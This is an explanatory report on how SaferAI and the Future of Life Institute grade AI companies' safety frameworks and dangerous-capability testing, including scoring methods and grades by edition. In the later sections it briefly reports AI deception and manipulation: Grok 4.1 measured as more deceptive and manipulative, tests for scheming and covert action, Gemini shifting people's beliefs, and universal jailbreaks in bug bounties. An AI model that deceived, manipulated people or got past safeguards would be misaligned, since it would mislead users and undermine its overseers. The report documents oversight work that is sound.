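# SaferAI's Ratings and the FLI AI Safety Index: How Outside Reviewers Grade AI Companies' Risk Assessment

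## What the two scorecards are and what they grade

SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) AI Safety Index are public scorecards on how well leading AI companies assess and manage the dangers of their own models. Both nonprofits launched their scorecards in late 2024. SaferAI scores companies' written policies for handling catastrophic risks. FLI asks a panel of outside experts to grade a wider range of conduct, including the safety tests a company has run on its current models and its treatment of whistleblowers.

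Both scorecards respond to the same problem. A company that builds a powerful model usually also designs and runs the tests of whether it is dangerous, interprets the results and chooses how much to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that such a company has an incentive to under-report an alarming result, or to pick lenient test conditions, because a bad result can mean a costly delay. The company may also have honest reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report on a bioweapons test might help somebody build a weapon. Outsiders usually can't tell why a company has withheld something, and have to judge from what it has released.

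### How companies test for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Many of these evaluations look like exams. One of the tests OpenAI used for its model GPT-5.5 was TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols written by experts. Twelve people with PhDs provided a human baseline for comparison with the model's score, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Other evaluations are closer to a practical task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network.

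The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. They can, for instance, give it software tools, let it reason for longer, fine-tune it, or use a "helpful-only" version that the company has not trained to refuse. The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.5 solved hacking challenges at least once in twelve tries. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in twelve is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily retry. A company that elicits weakly can wrongly conclude, in good faith, that its model is safe.

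Exams also don't show whether a model would help a real person do harm. A human uplift trial tests this directly by comparing, in a controlled experiment, how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute cites a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped fund. Novices did physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, some with language models (including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and some with only the internet. Trials like this can detect hands-on skill that a written test misses.

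Companies report their tests in a system card, also called a model card, which they publish with the model. System cards are the main window that outsiders have, and it is often a cloudy one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with advisers from 30 countries, cite research finding that evaluation reports omit details and are hard to interpret as a result. (Malcolm Murray of SaferAI was one of the review's writers.)

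Outsiders can check a company's work in two ways that are easy to confuse. In external testing, people outside the company get access to the model, ideally before its release, and run their own tests. In an independent review, outside experts check whether the company reported its own test results accurately, whether its tests were good enough to find a danger, and whether its conclusions follow from the results. A model can go through several rounds of external testing without anyone checking the company's own results.

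External testing also varies in strength. FLI asks whether the testers' organisation has ties to the developer, whether they choose their own methods, how much access they get, and whether they may publish without the developer's permission. Testers can tell the public little if they have only two weeks, work with a version of the model that still refuses harmful requests, and have no right to publish.

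### Frameworks and the if-then rule

A system card describes what a company did with one model, while a frontier safety framework (from here on, "framework") is a published policy on how the company will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September.

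Most of the other frameworks came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Four more companies have since joined. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the signatories that had not published one.

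At the core of most frameworks is an "if-then" rule: if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, then a certain safeguard must be in place. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the paper behind SaferAI's current ratings, describe what the complete version would look like:

1. The company states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm.
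2. It picks key risk indicators (KRIs), measurable signs of how much risk a model poses, such as a score on a hacking test, and sets a threshold for each.
3. It pairs each threshold with a required level on a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. One example would be that attempts to trick the model out of its refusals succeed less than 1% of the time.
4. It explains why meeting the control level keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance.
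5. If it cannot meet the control level, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

OpenAI's framework contains one of the more concrete thresholds, for AI self-improvement. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, a model crosses the threshold when it leads to a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. The pace is measurable, but on this test alone OpenAI would know that it had crossed the threshold only after months of very fast progress. The framework is less exact about how OpenAI must respond. It has two levels, High and Critical. For a model that reaches High, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. At Critical, it requires them during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI largely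 decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient.

Some frameworks lack even the outline of the rule. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have started to build on them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Under the Code, frameworks should have measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The wording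 of a framework therefore matters, and companies have a perverse incentive to keep it vague, because a company that promises to act "as appropriate" can rarely be caught breaking its promise.

### SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains that SaferAI created the ratings because the early frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explicitly draw on the risk management literature from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have refined the practice for decades. SaferAI adapted those industries' practices into its own risk management framework for AI, then turned the framework into scoring criteria.

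SaferAI stands to gain if companies and regulators take up the kind of risk management it recommends. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that SaferAI advises governments, state AI safety institutes and companies, and that it co-wrote the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that is one of the twelve SaferAI scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but SaferAI still devised the criteria, helped write one of the documents and then scored it. The OECD's profile page *Siméon Campos* also lists him as a technical expert at the international and European standards bodies. SaferAI relies on donors too, and a grantmaker weighing up its funding gap on the funding site Manifund described an organisation that combines ratings with standards work and direct policy advice. None of this shows that a particular score is wrong, and SaferAI publishes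 its reasoning for each one so that readers can check.

FLI is a larger presence in public debate and an openly campaigning one. It describes its goal as reducing large-scale risks from transformative technologies, and its recent projects include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". The panel that grades the companies consists mostly of academics, and FLI says it chose them for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest. But FLI selects the panel, the indicators and the evidence, and its outlook shows in some of the choices. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Endorsing that is a political position more than a safety practice. (The indicator counts toward a company's grade for information sharing, so it does not touch the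 grades for testing.)

For the Safety Frameworks domain of its index, the Future of Life Institute uses indicators that SaferAI developed and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, but its own panel assigns the grades. If both scorecards rate a company's framework poorly, that counts as somewhat less than two separate findings, because a passage that SaferAI overlooked or a criterion that it framed badly could affect both.

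### Promises and tests

In the Risk Assessment domain of its index, FLI grades the tests that companies have carried out on their current flagship models. It defines the domain's focus as "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". SaferAI, by contrast, now grades only companies' frameworks, though its first edition considered everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a system card may record something done only once. Considering all public material would give an advantage to companies that publish a great deal. System cards also vary too much in depth, even within one company, to be scored consistently.

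A company's written commitments can differ from what it does in practice. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (letting testers hunt for harmful behaviour without a fixed list) in research from 2022. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a reader of the framework can't tell whether the company still does it, and SaferAI gives no credit for it.

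SaferAI can overrate a company that writes a good framework but follows it poorly, and underrate a careful company that writes little down. It also scores whether a process appears in the framework, not whether the process is good. FLI gets closer to what companies do, but it cannot verify their reports and has to assume they are truthful. It also concentrates on publicly released models, because companies disclose too little about the ones they use only internally.

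The choice of evidence affects which companies get a grade. SaferAI can only grade companies that have a framework, so its paper includes Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA but leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had none. FLI's latest index grades DeepSeek and Alibaba but omits the other three. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear in both.

### Editions so far

- October 2024: SaferAI's first ratings.
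- December 2024: FLI's first index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), on six companies.
- July 2025: SaferAI's second ratings, now with 65 criteria, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported the day after their release, and FLI's second index, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).
- December 2025: SaferAI's paper on the twelve frameworks, and FLI's third index, the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), on eight companies.
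- July 2026: an update of SaferAI's ratings, and FLI's fourth index, on nine companies.

At the start of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. That edition uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, and covers tests of models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. SaferAI's paper is similarly dated, since it scores the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

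## SaferAI's ratings of companies' written commitments

### The first ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on October 2, 2024, scoring six companies from 0 to 5. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI a 0. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a "strong" rating required a score above 4.

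SaferAI's researchers read what each company had made public and judged how it looked for flaws in its models and how it planned to limit the danger. They ran no tests of their own, so a company that published nothing scored zero. Campos told Chow that xAI got its zero because it had published barely anything about risk management, and that he hoped this would change within six months. xAI published a draft framework within that time, in February 2025.

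### Whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind got worse

In the July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The press reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in October 2024, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind. Anthropic's earlier score of 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, so its score appears to have fallen by nine percentage points.

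The two numbers measure different things, though. Between the editions, SaferAI stopped counting system cards and research papers and scored only frameworks, deliberately accepting a narrower scope for more rigour. The change would lower the score of a company with good research and loosely worded policies. Campos described Google this way in July 2025, saying it did some good safety research but made few solid commitments.

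So the fall is weak evidence that either company became less careful. Their frameworks may also have got worse over those nine months, but the effect of that can't be separated from the change of method using the published scores. That would require scoring the 2024 frameworks on the 2025 criteria. xAI's rise from 0 is easier to interpret, because the company went from having no framework to having one.

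SaferAI says it will now keep its method fixed, which makes later comparisons more reliable. In its paper on the twelve frameworks, xAI's score fell two points to 16%, and SaferAI attributes several of the lower marks to vaguer wording in the August 2025 version of xAI's framework. Anthropic's score also fell, from 35% to 34%, apparently without a new version of its framework, though a one-point difference probably means very little.

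### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI derived its 65 criteria from the risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** how the company classifies known dangers, searches for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to actual harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is getting too dangerous or a safeguard too weak.
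- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards themselves, and the monitoring that shows whether they are still sufficient. SaferAI also puts most commitments about testing models here, including elicitation and how often tests happen.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

For each criterion, a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if SaferAI could not ask for more. The steps are smaller at the two ends because SaferAI wants to distinguish a company that ignores a subject from one that at least mentions it. Semafor described 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own scale uses similar language, but SaferAI sees only the document, so even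 a perfect score covers only what the company has promised in writing.

In one of the simpler criteria, SaferAI checks whether the company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI got 50% because it puts numbers on the misuse it wants to prevent (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but has no equivalent for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining what that means.

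Throughout the ratings, a company that writes "we may consider" an action scores lower than one that writes "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to "may consider". On some criteria, a company can make up for noncommittal wording by committing to an outside audit, since an auditor could check what it does.

SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are, then weights the four dimensions equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions. The average is 34.25%, which SaferAI reports as 34%.

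| | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

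The other six companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 18% (Amazon and Microsoft).

The four dimensions have equal weight, so governance, which includes committees and auditors, counts as much as risk analysis. This determines which company ranks first. Without governance, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic 29%. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, also ranks third because of its governance score. On the other three dimensions it averages about 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

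Google DeepMind's low score surprised some people because other scorecards rank it above Meta. SaferAI attributes the score partly to the company's frequent use of discretionary wording, such as a promise that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". It credits Meta with firmer commitments to model threats and to monitor its models after release. The rounded scores suggest that governance is another reason. The two companies have the same average on the first three dimensions, and Meta's one-point lead comes entirely from governance, where Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Google DeepMind does better than Meta on some individual points, such as tracking a wider range of dangers and giving more detailed reasons for the level of security it pairs with each capability.

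These scores are not the latest, since SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute also lists a new version of Anthropic's framework, and new versions of Google DeepMind's and Meta's from April 2026. Of the five companies in both scorecards, only OpenAI and xAI still had the same framework in June 2026 that SaferAI had scored for the paper.

### What companies promise about testing

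The strongest commitments concern how to run a test. OpenAI scored 90% on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, because it describes several ways to do this and shows clear expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%. Both recognise that testers should match what a realistic attacker could do, but neither quantifies this. Five of the twelve companies scored 0%. Any of those five could test a model with little effort, find nothing, and still comply with its own framework.

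SaferAI also rates how often companies commit to testing their models, since a model gains ability during training and can gain more afterwards when developers fine-tune it or give it better tools. Anthropic got 100% as the only company to define its testing frequency by both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean technology company, got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven companies got 10% or less. Seven also got 10% or less for explaining how they would allow for improvements after training, although Microsoft promises to re-test its models at least every six months for this reason.

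Companies are much vaguer about which result would worry them. SaferAI gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less on whether they state any threshold as a number. A typical framework refers to "meaningful uplift" without defining how much is meaningful. Suppose a human uplift trial finds that novices with a model complete a fifth more of the steps toward a pathogen than novices without one. Under most of these frameworks, the company could decide after seeing the result whether that uplift was meaningful.

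SaferAI gave no company more than 10% for setting a numerical standard that its protections against misuse must meet. Commitments to stop if safeguards prove inadequate got 50% at most. OpenAI says it would halt development of a model with Critical capabilities, but does not say whether it would withdraw one already in use. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

### How much risk companies say they will accept

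A threshold should follow from a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. SaferAI's ideal tolerance combines a probability with a severity over a period of time, for example a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage, and none of the companies offers anything like this.

Some companies specify how severe a harm would have to be, but not how probable. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such a harm it would consider unacceptable. xAI's limit of 100 deaths applies to a "non-trivial risk", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Companies also scored close to zero on explaining how they had set their risk tolerance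 and whether they had consulted anyone outside.

The law may be pushing companies toward common numbers for severity. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework now uses almost the same figures. That framework is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which SaferAI considered more comprehensive and scored instead. The California definition covers "foreseeable and material" risks, so it too leaves the probability unspecified.

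One reason for the gap is that estimating the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is far harder than estimating the failure rate of a valve. Another is that a false number could be worse than none. But a company that releases a model has in effect accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes the level down. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the company's thresholds are strict or lax.

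### Unknown dangers and outside checks

Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, usually some combination of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Few companies explain why they left out other dangers. Meta and xAI do the most to explain how a danger would turn into harm. Although xAI scores low elsewhere, it published what SaferAI considers the best example, which breaks biological and chemical weapon development into five steps at which an AI could help.

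Almost no company has a process for finding dangers it hasn't already listed. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that adversarial testing might turn up something new, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks". An early version of OpenAI's framework had a workstream dedicated to finding new categories of risk, but the company later dropped it from the document. In the newer frameworks that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in June 2026, Google DeepMind promises to keep considering whether other areas pose severe risks, and Meta describes exercises for judging whether new capabilities create novel risks. Anthropic still doesn't specify how it would look for new kinds of risk before it releases a model.

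The frameworks also give outsiders little power to check a company's work. No company scored more than 25% on having outsiders vet its test methods or contribute to them. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on letting others replicate their tests, but both companies still decide whether to allow it. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently, without interference or suppression.

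That last result means that no company has promised, as a general rule, to let evaluators publish their findings. An evaluator that finds something embarrassing can't cite the framework to insist on publishing it, and may have to consider whether the company will invite the evaluator back. The result doesn't show that any company has suppressed a report, and a company might grant the right to publish in its contract with a particular evaluator.

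### What companies could achieve by copying each other

SaferAI also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. The ceilings for the four dimensions, in the table's order, are 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%. They average 54%, three times the median score of 18%. SaferAI concludes that companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

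The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. SaferAI suggests this is mostly a problem of adoption, because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to set up risk committees and internal audits. Copying would help much less in risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is only 39%. SaferAI thinks good methods for setting tolerances and measuring risk may not exist yet.

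The peer ceiling probably makes the industry look somewhat better than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which SaferAI treats as the leaders in capability. As SaferAI acknowledges, a company with weaker models may find it easy to make ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out. Every score also involves some judgment, so taking the highest of twelve on each criterion will tend to pick out scores that were a little too generous.

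### Limits of the scores

SaferAI scores whether a company has a process, not how good it is. A company could earn a high mark for clearly defined capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. It could also commit to an outside audit and then hire an auditor who doesn't understand AI. To detect either problem, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

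The scores also depend on judgment, particularly in the middle of the scale, where the step from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" is worth 25 points. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. SaferAI published over 100,000 words of reasoning so that readers can see the basis for each score. Disagreements over individual scores could easily change the order at the top. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, which they don't, moving one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, and three such changes would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

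The totals are low partly because SaferAI deliberately measures a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop. It calls its criteria aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that the company manages a third of its risks. But SaferAI maintains that if a low-scoring framework accurately describes what a company does, the company's risk management is probably inadequate.

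Companies may also break their promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025. At the time, xAI's framework was still the February draft, which contained specific capability thresholds. According to SaferAI, Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds. xAI published the final version in August without them. It still scored 75% on SaferAI's criterion for telling the public about risks, tying with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for the highest score among the twelve companies.

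## The FLI index's grades for risk assessment

### How FLI arrives at a grade

FLI's staff collect the evidence, and outside experts grade it. For the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff reviewed system cards, research papers and news reports, and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, one for each of the index's six domains, with a column for every company and notes on the relevant laws. On June 3, 2026, they gave the sheets to a panel of seven experts.

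Each expert grades only the domains they know and gives each company one letter grade per domain. FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert might care mostly about outside testing and another about the company's own tests. FLI then converts the experts' letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. The overall grade is the average of the six domains, so Risk Assessment counts for a sixth of it.

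To encourage candor, FLI quotes some of the experts' comments anonymously and keeps their individual grades confidential, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). As a result, readers can't tell a C+ that every expert gave from one that averages a B+ and a D+.

The experts also get a written scale. For Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations and strong independent review. A C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. Although the domain is about testing, the scale also covers how well a company controls serious harms, and an A requires "no serious harm potential". Read literally, a company could not get an A if its excellent testing showed that its model was dangerous, though the experts have enough discretion to ignore that requirement.

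### The six indicators

Risk Assessment has had essentially the same six indicators since July 2025:

- **Dangerous-capability evaluations.** FLI records what each company tested, how, and what it concluded. The July 2026 sheet covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. It also notes whether the company released the same version of the model that it had tested. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of tests, but described the changes.
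- **Elicitation.** FLI looks at how clearly a company explains its methods. Meta reported giving its model Muse Spark command-line tools and up to 30 attempts at hacking challenges. xAI reported only that it had used versions of Grok 4.1 without safeguards.
- **Human uplift trials.** FLI looks for controlled experiments with realistic tasks and published methods, ideally using a model without safety filters.
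- **Independent review of safety evaluations.** FLI asks whether outside experts have checked the company's own tests, what data they could see, and whether anyone published their findings unredacted.
- **Pre-deployment external testing.** FLI records who tested the model before release and on what terms. The 2026 survey added questions about the testers' financial, governance and commercial ties to the company.
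- **Bug bounties.** These are rewards for outsiders who find ways to make a model misbehave. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on five biology questions. xAI's program excludes model behaviour. Meta's covers only privacy and security flaws, according to the grading sheet, although FLI's summary credits Meta with a bounty that covers catastrophic risks.

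### Grades in the four editions

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment, and neither did the next edition. The highest grades so far are the two Bs in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which also published the numerical scores behind the letter grades. Both companies that received a B were back at C+ by July 2026.

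| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B (3.18) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B (3.00) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C+ (2.68) | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | D (1.18) | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | D (1.18) | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ | F | D+ (1.50) | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.00) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D (1.00) | F |
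| Mistral AI | – | – | – | F |

Anthropic has had the highest overall grade in every edition of the index, and its score rose from 2.13 in December 2024 to 2.66 in July 2026. In the latest edition, OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

A company's grade can change for reasons unrelated to its testing. FLI cut the whole index from 42 indicators to 33 after the first edition, so the December 2024 grades are the hardest to compare with later ones. The panel has also changed. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels, but two other members left before July 2026 and one joined. FLI doesn't publish who graded which domain, and in December 2025 it required only three graders for each. If one of three graders gives a company a C instead of a B, the company's average falls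 by a third of a point, which is a whole step on the letter scale.

Six of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded in both December 2025 and July 2026 got a lower letter the second time. Z.ai had given the reviewers a reason to lower its grade. In December 2025 they had praised it for letting outside testers publish without censorship, but it then told FLI that it had commissioned no external testing before releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5. Other drops are harder to explain. DeepSeek and Alibaba went from D to F, although FLI was already urging both to publish basic evaluations when they got the D. Anthropic and OpenAI also got lower grades, even though FLI reported that the leaders had "maintained" their evaluation processes. These drops suggest that the reviewers graded more strictly in July 2026, possibly because the models had become more capable and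 the same tests looked less adequate.

### What the letters hide

FLI appears to round every average down to the letter below. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's 2.68 became a C+ (2.3), although it was only 0.02 short of a B- (2.7). This would explain why Anthropic's six domain letters in July 2026 average about 2.55 while FLI reports an overall score of 2.66. It also exaggerates some changes. OpenAI's overall score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, which was enough to turn a C+ into a C in FLI's table. (The text of the same edition still calls it a C+.)

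FLI reports that OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+. If FLI rounds down, all three averages lie between 2.3 and 2.7, so OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4 points and could be as small as 0.01. FLI published only letter grades for the domains in July 2026, so outsiders cannot check the size of the lead.

The declines since December 2025 are more certain. Anthropic's grade must have fallen by at least nearly half a point, and OpenAI's by at least 0.3. Google DeepMind's may not have changed.

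### Early complaints: too few tests, and weak links to risk

The panel's main complaint in December 2024 was that some companies had done almost nothing. The experts doubted that companies would resist commercial pressure to cut corners, and wanted third parties to validate every company's risk assessments. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further, telling the Future of Life Institute that none of the companies' safety work provided a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that systems built as "giant black boxes" might never allow one. If he is right, better testing could reveal more dangers but still couldn't prove a system safe.

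By July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three companies out of seven that reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harm such as bioterrorism. Reviewers credited Anthropic with the only biological-risk trials with human participants. They credited OpenAI with testing models before adding safeguards, and asked Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safeguards.

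One reviewer thought that even these three companies missed a basic standard of risk assessment, because they rarely explained how a given test related to the risk it was meant to measure. For example, a model that beats most PhDs at a written exam on fixing failed laboratory protocols might be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, or it might only have been trained on more papers than they have read. The company has to argue for one interpretation and acknowledge what the exam leaves out. Because the companies rarely made such arguments, the reviewer had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time", and the small investment in outside testing lowered that confidence further.

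### December 2025: better tests of a few risks

The December 2025 grades were higher, and the reviewers' comments were more positive. They praised all three leading companies for some well-designed experiments and strong elicitation. They thought that OpenAI covered the widest set of risks and that Anthropic had relatively extensive bug bounties. xAI and Z.ai had begun to share more about their testing.

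Much of the criticism concerned what companies chose to test. Even for biological weapons, which they study heavily, they relied on specific tasks and did little to test models under adversarial conditions or in realistic use. They also did little to draw out knowledge that a model has but doesn't reveal in its answers. No company had estimated the probability that the superintelligence it hopes to build would escape control. One reviewer objected that nobody assessed environmental risks, such as water pollution from data centres. It is fair to ask companies about those risks, but they can't assess them by testing models for dangerous capabilities.

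The panel also found that no company had run an uplift trial on its current flagship model or obtained a truly independent review. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged limits on what outside testers could publish before a release.

### July 2026: broad testing, with the same gaps

Two reviewers praised OpenAI in July 2026 for the breadth of its risk coverage. Its tests of GPT-5.5 included attacks on 15 simulated networks, an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software, and problems based on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Five outside organisations also tested the model, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for scheming. However, the grading sheet has no entry for OpenAI under manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested their models for manipulation, and FLI faulted Meta for leaving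 it out.

Another reviewer praised Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research, scheming and misalignment. For Claude Opus 4.7, these included tests of whether the model could act covertly and a review of its behaviour during training. Anthropic also ran task-based tests of research ability, but did not base its decision on them when it concluded that Opus 4.7 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. It reached that conclusion because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace at which its models' capabilities were improving, and because the officer responsible for its framework judged, from staff's experience with Opus 4.7, that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers.

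Some tests have also become too easy. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 96% of single attempts at the hacking challenges in Cybench, and Anthropic reported that its latest models had saturated nearly all tests of this kind. OpenAI's model had also saturated the company's professional-level hacking challenges. Evaluators can use a saturated test to confirm that a model is capable, but not to measure how much more dangerous it is than the previous one.

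Reviewers thought xAI's assessment had "gaping holes", including weak elicitation and no data on AI research. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but the company assigned no risk level to the result. Meta did better than before, with more tests of its own and more outside testers. The other four companies gave reviewers little to grade. Z.ai published a score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but it presented the score as a sign of ability and did not assess the risk.

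One panelist objected to companies' whole approach to risk assessment, arguing that they define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never discuss how they chose the risks. The reviewers also worried about "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than rivals' when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

#### Uplift trials

FLI found no human uplift trial on any of the nine flagship models, which one reviewer called "a big threat vector". Anthropic had run two trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. For Opus 4.7, it relied on expert red-teaming, long practical tasks and automated tests. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomized uplift trial since GPT-5. Google DeepMind came closest with a study of whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate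 people, in which the odds of participants changing a belief were up to 3.6 times as high as with a non-AI baseline. An uplift trial would instead test what users could do to others with the model's help.

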